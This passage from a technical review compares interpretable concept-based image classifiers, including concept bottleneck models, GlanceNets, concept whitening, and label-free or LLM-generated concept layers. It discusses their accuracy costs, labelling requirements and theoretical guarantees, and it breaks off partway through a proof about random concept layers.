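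The tasks suited both models, which limits what their comparable accuracy shows. Marconato and colleagues generated the final labels from the factors, for example by grouping the celebrity photographs according to their attributes. They also kept only the ten of 40 celebrity attributes that an ordinary bottleneck could fit well. The concepts therefore contained nearly everything needed to predict the label. The experiments show that adding a decoder to a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy, but they don't measure how much less accurate a GlanceNet would be than a black-box model when its concepts are incomplete.

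GlanceNets also reject unfamiliar inputs instead of classifying them. During training, the model learns a typical code for each class. It then rejects an input if the input's code is too far from every class's typical code or if the decoder reconstructs the input too poorly. The researchers set the thresholds to accept 95% of the training examples, which implies that the model also rejects about one familiar input in twenty.

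They tested this by training models on images of handwritten 4s and 5s, with each digit as a concept. They then used a classifier to sort the other eight digits into odd and even based on the two concept values. Sorting them better than chance is a sign of leakage, which means that a concept's representation contains information that its true label does not. On a scale from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect sorting, an ordinary bottleneck scored about 28% and a GlanceNet about 2%. The GlanceNet rejected roughly 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and the researchers gave each rejected digit a random label. Without the rejection step, its score rose to about 30%. The improvement therefore came from rejecting unfamiliar digits, and the GlanceNet's concept values leaked no less information than the ordinary bottleneck's.

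### Concept whitening: rotating the axes of an ordinary classifier

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) uses the same freedom to rotate the latent space that causes problems for VAEs. The method needs no decoder and replaces one normalisation layer in an ordinary image classifier with a layer that performs two operations.

The first operation, whitening, gives every dimension an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between dimensions, although they may still share information in other ways. If *h* is the representation, μ its average and Σ its covariance matrix, the layer computes *W*(*h* − μ), where *W* satisfies *W*ᵀ*W* = Σ⁻¹. Any rotation of the result has these same properties, so the researcher is free to choose one. The second operation is a rotation that makes example images of the first concept score as high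 as possible on the first axis, those of the second concept on the second axis, and so on. Training alternates between learning the classification task and updating this rotation, which happens once every 20 batches of images.

The example images can come from a separate dataset, so nobody has to label concepts in the main one. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes in Places365, a large photograph collection, and took their concepts from cropped pictures of objects such as beds, books and airplanes in another dataset. They started from trained networks and needed only one more pass through the data. Accuracy barely changed in the four networks, falling from 54.5% to 53.9% in the worst case and rising from 55.3% to 55.5% in the best. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

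Whitening also separated the concepts better than adding a loss for classifying them, which does not by itself give the concepts separate directions. Chen and colleagues measured how similar the representations of different concepts were, relative to the similarity within each concept. The ratio was 0.94 in a standard network, 0.85 with the added loss and 0.35 with whitening.

The method loses little accuracy because the layer keeps all of its dimensions, most of them unnamed, and the rest of the network can use every one. A few named axes among hundreds restrict the classifier very little, but they also explain only a small part of its prediction. In a test on skin lesions, Chen and colleagues named two axes "age under 20" and "size 10 mm or more", then measured how much the error grew when they shuffled the values on each axis. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size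 axis mattered more than most, but the most important of the 512 axes had no name. Judging by the images that scored highest on it, that axis seemed to respond to the border of the lesion, which doctors also consider important. Accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, was 72.26% with whitening and 71.65% without it. The researchers suggested that whitening itself made training easier, so the gain is not evidence that naming the axes helped.

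An axis may also fail to represent the concept it is named after. When the researchers whitened the second layer of a network, the images that scored highest for "airplane" showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed". In the sixteenth layer, the top images for "airplane" did show airplanes. The rotation finds the best available direction for a concept, but an early layer may have no direction that represents it.

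### Sparse Concept Anchoring

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) fix the positions of a few chosen concepts during training so that they are easy to remove later, and let the rest of the representation organise itself. They tested this on a very small autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds RGB colours.

The network rescales every code to length 1, which places it on a sphere. One loss term pushes the codes of different colours apart. Another, 1 − *z*·*v*, pulls the code *z* of each example labelled "red" towards a fixed direction *v*. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples had this label, or about 0.09%.

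To suppress red in the finished network, Fraser and Wielopolski subtracted the part of the code that points along *v*, replacing *z* with *z* − (*z*·*v*)*v*. This raised the mean squared error for pure red from 0.00 to 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 that replacing red with medium grey would give. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white did not change.

Permanent removal was harder. When the researchers deleted the red dimension's weights, the error rose by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, the opposite of red. Anchoring had put red at one end of the dimension but had not kept other colours away from the other end. They then trained a second network with extra terms that push all examples out of the red dimension, while the labelled reds are still pulled in. Deleting the dimension in this network raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan unchanged. These figures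 come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs, and the selectivity of permanent removal varied considerably between runs.

Before any removal, both networks rebuilt the listed colours with an error of 0.00, so anchoring did not visibly worsen reconstruction. But this test is easy because a colour consists of three numbers and a four-dimensional code of length 1 also has three degrees of freedom, so the network never had to discard anything to make room for the anchored concept. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that language would be harder, since its concepts are more ambiguous and depend on context. They also do not know how many concepts a network can anchor before its performance suffers.

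### How many labels does a guarantee require?

The few-label experiments showed that 100 labels can be enough, but they gave no guarantee. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, provide one by splitting the problem into two steps. An existing method first separates the factors without concept labels, and a small set of labels then determines which dimension corresponds to which concept.

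The first step needs additional information or an assumption to get around the impossibility theorem. Causal representation learning methods, which try to recover the underlying causes of the data, use information such as the order of images in a video or the effects of known actions. Fokkema and colleagues assume that such a method has succeeded perfectly. Each learned dimension then represents one true factor, but the order of the dimensions is unknown and each may have its own scale. They also assume that each concept corresponds to one factor, although an extension allows groups of factors.

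For the second step, they predict each concept from all the learned dimensions at once, with a penalty that pushes the weights of entire dimensions to zero. Ideally, only one dimension keeps a sizeable weight for each concept. A final matching step ensures that no two concepts claim the same dimension. With *d* concepts, *p* features computed from each dimension, and noise of variance *s*² in the concept labels, the estimated weights are within an error *E* of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ for all concepts together, if the number of labelled examples is at least

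64*c*²*s*²(*p* + √(8*p* log(*d*/δ)) + 8 log(*d*/δ)) / *E*².

The constant *c* depends on how strongly the learned dimensions are correlated. The theorem requires every correlation to be below 1/14 (about 0.07), and *c* grows without limit as the correlations approach that value.

Suppose there are ten concepts and one feature per dimension, no correlation exceeds 1/28, the noise is a tenth as large as the true weight, and the required confidence is 95%. Matching the concepts correctly then takes about 2,500 labelled examples. With a thousand concepts, it takes only about 4,500, because the number of concepts, *d*, appears inside a logarithm. Fokkema and colleagues also give a more flexible version that allows almost any one-to-one relation between a dimension and its concept, but it guarantees a correct match only as the number of labels grows without limit.

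In experiments, far fewer labels were often enough. The table shows the share of concepts that the linear version matched to the wrong dimension for three encoders. The last column shows how much of the concepts' variation the matched dimensions explained with 10,000 labels.

| Encoder and data | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
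| DMS-VAE, simulated time series | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| iVAE, simulated time series | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 28% |
| CITRIS-VAE, images of 3D objects | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| iVAE, images of 3D objects | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48% |

The number of labels needed depends heavily on how well the encoder has already separated the factors. On the same simulated data, 20 labels were enough with one encoder, but 1,000 still left mistakes with the other. Concept values can be poor even when every concept is matched to the right dimension, as in the second row, where the matched dimensions explained only 28% of the variation. The guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that the encoder has recovered the factors perfectly.

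An ordinary neural network with no guarantee matched the concepts about as well, but took about 100 times as much computing time. With 20 labels on the CITRIS-VAE images, its error rate was 11%, compared with 34% for the method with the guarantee. The theorem's main contribution is to state conditions under which a few labels are enough, and real datasets may not meet those conditions.

### When factors are correlated

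The assumption of low correlation matters because properties in real data often occur together, as "airplane" and "sky" do in an example from Chen and colleagues. Whitening requires the two axes to be uncorrelated, so if the concepts are correlated, at least one axis must deviate from its concept. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and both axes deviate equally, neither axis can have a correlation above about 0.89 with its own concept, however many labels are available. Chen and colleagues suggested a looser version in which related concepts share a group of axes and only the groups must be uncorrelated.

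A similar conflict arises in VAE variants that penalize dependence between latent dimensions. Jacobsen and Duraisamy warn that this penalty is undesirable when the true factors are correlated. If labels are added in that case, matching them requires correlated dimensions, which the penalty discourages.

Correlation can also make the labels ambiguous. Fokkema and colleagues describe a model trained on photographs from Switzerland that learns to associate "cow" with mountains. If every labelled cow stands in front of a mountain, a dimension that detects mountains fits the labels as well as one that detects cows. A few pictures of cows on flat land would help distinguish the two, but more labels from the same photographs would not.

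The evidence on how much correlation hurts in practice is mixed. Marconato and colleagues report that GlanceNets work even when the factors are not disentangled, but their example has only two concepts, the digits 4 and 5, and each training image contains exactly one of them. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) concludes instead that GlanceNets are insufficient when the true concepts are not disentangled, and that they need a moderate but non-trivial number of concept labels. In simulations, Fokkema and colleagues found that their matching method still worked at correlations well above the limit in their theorem. Those simulations started with correctly separated dimensions, so they tested the matching but not the harder task of separating correlated factors.

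### Does disentanglement improve other tasks?

Researchers had hoped that disentangled codes would make later learning easier, because a new classifier could learn which factors matter from a few examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this in 2018 by training classifiers to predict the factors from the codes. They divided the accuracy with 100 training examples by the accuracy with 10,000, so a higher ratio means more efficient learning. More disentangled codes did not reliably have a higher ratio.

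Codes with better disentanglement scores were associated with higher accuracy on the dSprites datasets and, to some extent, on another set of simple shapes, but not on the other datasets. Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy, since some of the scores may also be higher for codes that contain more information. They added that few of their models were well disentangled, and that models trained with labels might behave differently.

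The few-label study partly supported this. Models trained on labels often led to more accurate classifiers than models selected with labels, and models trained with no labels at all often did significantly worse. But these classifiers again had to predict the factors of variation, which are the properties the labels described. A gain on that task is weak evidence of a gain on tasks that depend on other properties.

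Earlier researchers had successfully used codes from β-VAEs for several purposes, including transferring skills to new settings in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Locatello and colleagues doubted that disentanglement explained these successes. Accuracy is therefore a weaker reason to name the dimensions than being able to inspect and edit them, as Fraser and Wielopolski did when they removed red.

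### A code that must rebuild the input

A concept bottleneck model can discard everything about an image except the listed concepts, but a VAE's decoder has to rebuild the whole image, including the parts that are irrelevant to the label. If the named factors do not describe the whole input, the latent code needs extra unnamed dimensions or the reconstruction suffers. Concept whitening has no decoder, but it also keeps the layer's unnamed dimensions. Task accuracy alone therefore does not measure everything lost by using these methods. For example, a GlanceNet might classify as well as a bottleneck model but rebuild its inputs poorly.

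In return, the decoder lets researchers check what a dimension means by changing one number in the code, generating a new image and seeing what is different. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, ran this check on images of simple 3D shapes. In a model trained with the usual supervised term, changing the dimension for object colour sometimes altered the object's shape instead. The term had trained the encoder to predict the labels, but nothing had directly trained the decoder to use them in the same way.

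Nie and colleagues corrected this by also training the decoder to rebuild labelled images from their true factor values. On three synthetic datasets, with labels for 1% to 2.5% of the images, this improved the MIG in most comparisons and brought the encoder's predictions closer to the true values. One per cent of dSprites is over 7,000 images, so the method used far more labels than the smallest sets in the few-label study. An ordinary concept bottleneck model trains the encoder to read each named factor from the image, but this method also trains the decoder to draw the image from those factors.

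## How much accuracy is lost when people label the concepts?

Koh and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost by training six models on each of their two datasets, the bird photographs and the knee x-rays. Three were concept bottleneck models, one for each way of training them. The fourth, the "standard" model, had the same architecture, including a layer with one dimension per concept, but was trained only on the final labels. The fifth lacked that narrow layer. The sixth was a multi-task network, which had no bottleneck but was trained to predict the concepts as well as the label. The table shows the models' errors on held-out data. For the x-rays, the error is the root-mean-square error of the arthritis grade on a scale from 0 to 3.

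| Model | Wrong species (birds) | Error in grade (x-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard without the narrow layer | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Multi-task | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck models lost no accuracy, and two of them were about 5% more accurate than the standard model. On the birds, all three lost accuracy. The joint model was 2.4 percentage points worse than the standard model, and the sequential model made 39% more mistakes. Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models as comparable to the standard ones, which is reasonable for the joint model but less so for the sequential one.

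### Which model to compare with

How much accuracy a bottleneck loses depends on the baseline. A developer deciding whether to collect concept labels would compare it with the standard model. A developer who already has the labels could also train a multi-task network on them, and that network did better than the standard model on both datasets. Compared with the multi-task network, the joint bottleneck loses 3.7 points of accuracy on the bird dataset. The sequential bottleneck loses 8.1 points, so it makes 50% more mistakes than the multi-task network.

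On the x-rays, the joint and sequential models beat the standard model by 0.023 but the multi-task network by only 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. The multi-task network still does not allow interventions, however.

### Why these two tasks suit the method

The majority vote makes the bird task much easier for a bottleneck because it gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, and each species has its own combination. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this makes the 112 concepts complete by construction, so anyone who knew all the labels for a photograph could look up the species.

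The original annotations of individual photographs contain much less information about the species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs, or about 84% when counting only annotations that the crowdworkers were sure of. Some labels disagree because a leg or tail is out of sight, and others because males and females of a species look different.

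Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to name the species in each photograph from its human annotations alone. The best of them, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, far below the 100% that the majority-vote labels would allow. A model that sees the image could do better, because the annotations are imperfect. A single crowdworker annotated each photograph, sometimes marking attributes of the body and tail when only the head was visible, and yes-or-no labels discard differences of degree.

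The choice of labels also affects a bottleneck model's accuracy. A joint model built on ResNet-18 reached 72.6% species accuracy when Saralajew and colleagues trained it with majority-vote labels, and 58.2% with the labels of individual photographs. Even the lower figure is well above 37.5%, so the model's concept values must carry information that the annotations lack. Some of this information may be real evidence for the concepts that the annotators missed, and some may be unrelated to the named concepts.

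The joint model also benefited from its weight λ, which Koh and colleagues tuned for task accuracy, so its 2.4-point loss reflects a favourable setting. The sequential model, which has no such weight to tune, lost 6.8 points. The joint model's concept error was slightly lower too, at 3.1% against 3.4%. This is likely because the majority vote gave every image of a species the same concept labels. A model that recognises the species can infer all of those labels, so training on the species can improve both predictions.

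The x-ray task suited the bottleneck because radiologists base the grade on these same concepts. Merging grades 0 and 1 also helped, because the concepts mostly don't distinguish between them. Koh and colleagues found that including the eight rarest features made the predicted grades less accurate, because there were too few examples for the encoder to learn to recognise them.

### What a missing concept costs

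Suppose that four equally common species differ only in the colour of their wings and the shape of their beak:

| Species | Dark wings | Hooked beak |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D | no | no |

Identifying the species takes two bits of information, and each concept supplies one, so a bottleneck with both concepts can always be right. If people have labelled only "dark wings", one bit is missing. The predictor then receives the same value for A and B and must give the same answer for both, so it is right about at most half of these birds. The same applies to C and D, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however good the encoder is and however many photographs it is trained on. A black-box model that uses the beak could still reach 100%.

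The general argument works in the same way. A predictor that sees only the concept values *c* gives one answer for each combination of values, and its best choice is the label that is most common for that combination. Its accuracy is therefore at most

Σ_c p(*c*) max_y p(*y*|*c*).

If the input determines the label, a black-box model can in principle always be right. A bottleneck model can match it only if the concept values also determine the label, so that the conditional entropy H(Y|C) is zero. If the concept set is incomplete, some examples with different labels have the same concept values, and the bottleneck model can't classify them all correctly.

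When the input leaves some doubt about the label, the cost appears most directly in the cross-entropy loss. The lowest average loss is H(Y|X) for a model that sees the input and H(Y|C) for a model that sees only the concepts. If the input determines the concepts, the difference is

H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X|C),

which is the missing information itself. Accuracy is a coarser measure and does not always fall. Suppose a missing concept would tell the model whether a bird is a crow with probability 80% or 100%. The best answer is "crow" in both cases, so the model without the concept is less well informed about its chances of being right but makes no additional mistakes.

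A model that predicts from *k* hard (0 or 1) concept values can give at most 2^*k* different answers, one for each combination. With five concepts, it could identify at most 32 of 200 equally common species, or 16%. Telling all 200 apart takes at least eight concepts. Far more are needed with real attributes, because many species share them and some attributes nearly repeat each other.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds by training bottleneck models with different numbers of concepts. Independently trained models lost more accuracy when there were few concepts than models that allow more leakage. With 22 concepts, an independent model reached 47.6%, against 73.3% for a model with a large side channel. This fits the argument above, because an independent model's predictor learns from the human labels and cannot learn to use anything else in the concept values. In a joint model, training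 on the species labels can push the "dark wings" value slightly higher for species A than for species B, which gives the predictor the missing information it needs to tell them apart.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a related curve, limiting how many of the 312 original bird attributes a model may use. Accuracy was 6.4% with five active concepts, 17.7% with 20, 30.8% with 50 and 40.7% with 100. It peaked at 41.8%, while a linear classifier using the same network's whole representation reached 56.5%. The flattening suggests that using more of these attributes would not have closed the gap. However, in this experiment people only named the attributes, and a network trained on captioned images scored each image for them. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the network recognized the attributes poorly, not because there were too few of them.

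### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons using human-labelled concepts show anything from a large loss of accuracy to a small gain. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared several concept models with a black-box model on the bird dataset, the animal dataset AwA2 and aPY, a varied set of everyday photographs. The plain models in the table are ordinary bottlenecks with hard or soft values, trained jointly or independently.

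| Dataset | Black-box model | Plain bottleneck models | Best concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.9% | 63.9–70.8% | 77.8% |
| AwA2 | 89.3% | 83.6–87.6% | 88.6% |
| aPY | 86.6% | 79.2–79.7% | 87.9% |

The best concept models were all trained with a penalty on how much the concept values reveal about the image. On the bird dataset and AwA2, the best model also represented each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, which can let through more information besides the concept itself. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than a plain bottleneck's of how well a model can predict from the named concepts alone.

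Plain models lost at least 21 points on the birds, several times the loss that Koh and colleagues found. Part of this loss comes from short training. Galliamov and colleagues trained their plain models for 100 passes through the data. When they extended this to 1,000 passes, the soft joint model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.5%. Its concept accuracy stayed at about 96%, so better concept recognition does not explain the improvement.

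The black-box baselines also differ greatly. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 78.25% on the bird dataset in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), while the standard model of Koh and colleagues reached 82.5%. The best concept model in the table is 14 points behind its own baseline but half a point behind that ResNet-50. A reported accuracy loss on this dataset means little unless the concept model and its baseline use the same pretrained network and similar training.

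Some of the loss comes from how a model handles its concepts, and can be reduced without adding more concepts. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several bottlenecks on the birds with ResNet-18. Soft and hard concept values gave almost the same accuracy, 67.5% and 67.3%. A new model reached 72.4% with hard values by learning which concepts tend to occur together, such as a black crown and a black throat. Stronger pretrained networks raise the accuracy of both bottlenecks and baselines. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 84.6% for the bottleneck and 86.7% for the baseline, using machine-generated concepts and a network called DINOv2.

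### Less data, new backgrounds and corrections

On the x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the 21,340 training images was as accurate as the standard model trained on all of them. There was no comparable saving in training data on the birds. The joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard model when there were few training photographs, but the sequential and independent models were less accurate than the standard model at every training set size.

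Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified linear case to see when a bottleneck should learn faster. The input has *d* numbers, the *k* concepts are weighted sums of them plus noise of variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². With many training examples, the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable satisfies

excess error of the bottleneck / excess error of the standard model ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

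With ten concepts, 1,000 input numbers and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the ratio is only guaranteed to be below about 0.51. The bottleneck learns faster because it uses the noisy label to fit only ten weights instead of 1,000, and fits the rest using the cleaner concept labels. The analysis assumes a complete set of concepts, so it fits the x-ray task better than most others.

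Bottleneck models can also be more accurate than standard models when backgrounds are misleading. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. During training, each species always appeared in one type of place, such as a forest path. For the test, they reassigned the places, so the same species might appear in a coffee shop. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the test images, against 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background poorly predicted it.

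The protection was only partial, since the joint model's error still more than doubled from 19.9% and its concept error rose from 3.1% to 6.9%. The test also tied the backgrounds to the species, not to the concepts. If every black-winged bird in the training data had appeared over water, the bottleneck could have learned to treat water as evidence of black wings. Koh and colleagues therefore do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

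Corrections can more than make up for the initial loss of accuracy, if someone is available to make them. In Park's experiments, five corrections raised the accuracy of an ordinary hard bottleneck on the birds from 67.3% to 76.8%. The new model improved more, from 72.4% to 96.9%, because it revises its other concept predictions after each correction. If someone confirms that a bird has a black crown, for example, the model also assigns a higher probability to a black throat.

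The majority-vote labels probably explain much of this success, since a few answers that always fit the species can rule out most of the other species that the image leaves possible. Park also simulated mistaken answers. The new model's accuracy, averaged over the whole sequence of corrections, was 99.3% when every answer was correct. When one answer in five was wrong, it was 82.3% if the model treated every answer as correct and 93.7% if the model allowed for mistakes.

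### The expense of labelling

These benefits depend on labels that an ordinary classifier does not need. The bird dataset has 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or nearly 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements. Labelling each of the 112 final concepts once per species would take only 22,400 judgements, but would miss differences between birds of the same species. Medical concepts need fewer judgements per image, but the people who make them are more expensive. Two expert readers assessed the arthritis grade and joint-space narrowing in the x-rays, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, while a single reader assessed the other features.

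Koh and colleagues argue that concept labels can be worth paying for in medicine, where another training example may require an invasive or costly procedure, while a doctor who is already examining an image can record a few more features at little extra cost. Their x-ray model needed only a quarter as many images, but each image needed ten concept labels. Paying for labels is harder to justify for photographs that anyone can download.

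One way to save money is to label only some of the concepts in each image. When Park removed 70% of the concept labels at random, the soft bottleneck's accuracy on the birds fell only from 67.5% to 65.3%. The new model's accuracy fell further, from 72.4% to 65.6%, so it lost nearly all of its advantage over the soft bottleneck. The majority vote again makes the task easier, because it gives every photograph of a species the same labels. Each species has about 24 training photographs, so about seven of them keep any given label, and those seven show what the missing labels were. If the labels described individual photographs, the remaining ones would be a poorer guide to the missing ones.

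Wrong labels reduce accuracy far more than missing ones. In one experiment by Park and colleagues, increasing the noise in the training labels lowered concept accuracy from 93.8% to 85.4%, but task accuracy fell from 61.8% to 5.0%. The label predictor combines many concepts at once, so even a modest error rate on each can leave few images with a combination that leads to the right label. Cheap annotation can therefore reduce accuracy more than the bottleneck itself does, and this loss is hard to detect from average concept accuracy.

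## Can machine-generated concepts remove the accuracy cost?

Since 2022, several groups have built concept bottlenecks without having people label the concepts in the task's own images. They freeze a pretrained network and fit a concept layer on top of it. The concepts come from another dataset, a language model or the network itself. This removes most of the labelling work and makes it practical to use thousands of concepts instead of a hundred. The best of these models come close to a black-box model's accuracy, and some exceed it. But concept layers with random weights can also come close, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything.

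### Concepts from other datasets and from text

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a frozen network that turns an image *x* into a representation *f*(*x*). For each concept they collect images that show it and images that do not, which can come from a different dataset. They then fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's vector *v*. The concept value of a new image is

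(*f*(*x*) · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²,

which measures how far the image lies in that direction. Finally, a linear predictor computes the label from the concept values. A penalty pushes most of its weights to exactly zero, so that each label depends on relatively few concepts.

They used 50 pairs of images per concept. On the bird photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar accuracy. For everyday photographs, they took 170 concepts, such as "snow" and "stripes", from Broden, an existing collection of labelled images.

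Text can replace even these examples. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned images so that a picture and a matching description get similar vectors. Encoding the word "stripes" therefore gives a concept vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their words from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". This works only when the frozen network is CLIP's own image encoder, because the image and text vectors must share one space.

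The loss of accuracy varied widely. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the original model reached 70.1%, the version with 170 Broden concepts 52.0%, and the version with 527 concepts from text 60.0%. On the birds, accuracy fell only from 61.2% to 58.8%. For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how reliably a model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. The original model scored 0.963, and the version with eight concepts scored 0.947. On a second set of lesion images, the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736, which is a clear loss, although they describe it as matching the original model.

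They also built a hybrid that adds a second linear predictor, which takes the whole representation as input and corrects the errors of the concept part. This raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 68.0%, but the recovered accuracy does not come from named concepts because the second predictor is a side channel.

### Concept lists from a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of concepts as well. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted any concept that was longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or another concept, or apparently absent from the training images.

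CLIP labels the training images by scoring each one against every remaining concept. Each concept value is a weighted sum of the frozen network's features. Training adjusts the weights until each concept's values vary across the images much as CLIP's scores do, with strong scores counting most. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped any concept whose values still matched CLIP's scores poorly on held-out images. The last step is again a sparse linear predictor, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Because CLIP only supplies training targets, the frozen network can be of any kind.

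| Dataset | Black-box model | Black-box model with a sparse last layer | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The bottleneck model is 2.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the ordinary black-box model. Oikarinen and colleagues also compare it with the sparse black-box model, find that the bottleneck model is more accurate on three of the five datasets, and conclude that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. That comparison separates the effect of the concepts from the effect of sparsity, but anyone who replaces an ordinary network with the bottleneck model gets both effects.

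Their comparison with the post-hoc model is less informative. They list that model at 59.6% on the birds, beside a black-box model at 76.7%, an apparent loss of 17 points. But the black-box model in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments reached only 61.2%.

A language model can also propose concepts that no image can show, such as "loud music" in one label-free model, and CLIP will still score them. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) therefore replaces CLIP's scores with an object detector, Grounding DINO, which takes a phrase and draws boxes around the matching parts of an image. For each training image, the detector looks for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. A concept counts as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence, and a concept that it never finds is dropped from the list. The resulting yes-or-no labels are used to train the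 concept layer much as human labels would be.

This model reached 75.8% accuracy on the birds and 73.2% on ImageNet with a predictor that used an average of five concepts per class. The black-box networks in the table, which have the same architectures, scored only 0.9 and 3.0 points higher.

### Accuracy in 2026

Some newer papers report no accuracy loss. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the name of each class and a few varied example images, so that it would list visible features. They then merged concepts that CLIP scored almost identically across the images. Their model beat a linear probe on the same frozen network on all 11 datasets, by an average of 2.2 points. It reached 70.1% on the bird dataset, against 67.4% for the probe, and 74.0% on ImageNet, against 72.6%.

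The concept layer computes its values from the same representation that the probe uses, so it can't contain more information about the image. The gain must come from how the model is fitted, and the concept labels are one possible cause. A training image gets the label "present" only if its CLIP score for the concept is high enough and the concept was listed for the image's class. Training on these labels therefore gives the concept layer some information about the class.

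Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, present a set of methods called CBM-Suite and find that the accuracy gap depends heavily on the network and the task. With Perception Encoder, a strong recent image network, their bottleneck reached 96.1% on 100 ImageNet classes, against 96.6% for a linear probe. With the older ResNet-50, it reached only 35.4% on Places365 scenes, against 47.3%. They also report 92.5% on CIFAR-100, far above the label-free model's 65.1%, but they used a much stronger frozen network, so the comparison is weak evidence about the bottleneck itself.

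De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that a list written in advance may omit what the task needs or include what the network cannot detect. They take the concepts from the black-box model instead, in four steps:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the model's representations. This is a network that rebuilds each representation from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given image. Ideally, each number responds to one recognisable thing.
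2. For each number, GPT-4.1 sees ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. These labels train a new concept layer, and a sparse linear predictor computes the class from it.

The third step is there because a name is only a guess at what the number responds to. Retraining on labels for that name ties the concept value to the name instead of the original number. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

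With about five concepts behind each decision, accuracy was 73.7% on the birds, against 76.7% for the black-box model, 72.8% against 79.4% on skin lesions, and 72.2% against 76.2% on ImageNet. Allowing more concepts narrowed these gaps but didn't close them. The concept layer reproduced its labels fairly well. On the birds, it ranked an image labelled as having a concept above one labelled as lacking it 90% of the time, against 62% for a version of VLG-CBM. De Santis and colleagues point out that this shows only that the concepts are learnable and consistent, because GPT-4.1 supplied the test labels too.

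### Random concepts that predict well

Schmalwasser and colleagues built the meaningless concept layers mentioned earlier by drawing the weights from a normal distribution and freezing them, then trained only the label predictor. As they added more random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Concept layers built from Broden, ConceptNet or GPT-3.5 were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size.

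They explain this by proving that a predictor can undo a random concept layer. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The representations lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, usually far fewer than the *d* numbers in each representation. Every representation can then be written as *a* = *Uz*, where *z* holds *m* numbers and *U* is fixed.
- The original classifier is linear, so it computes softmax(*Wa*).
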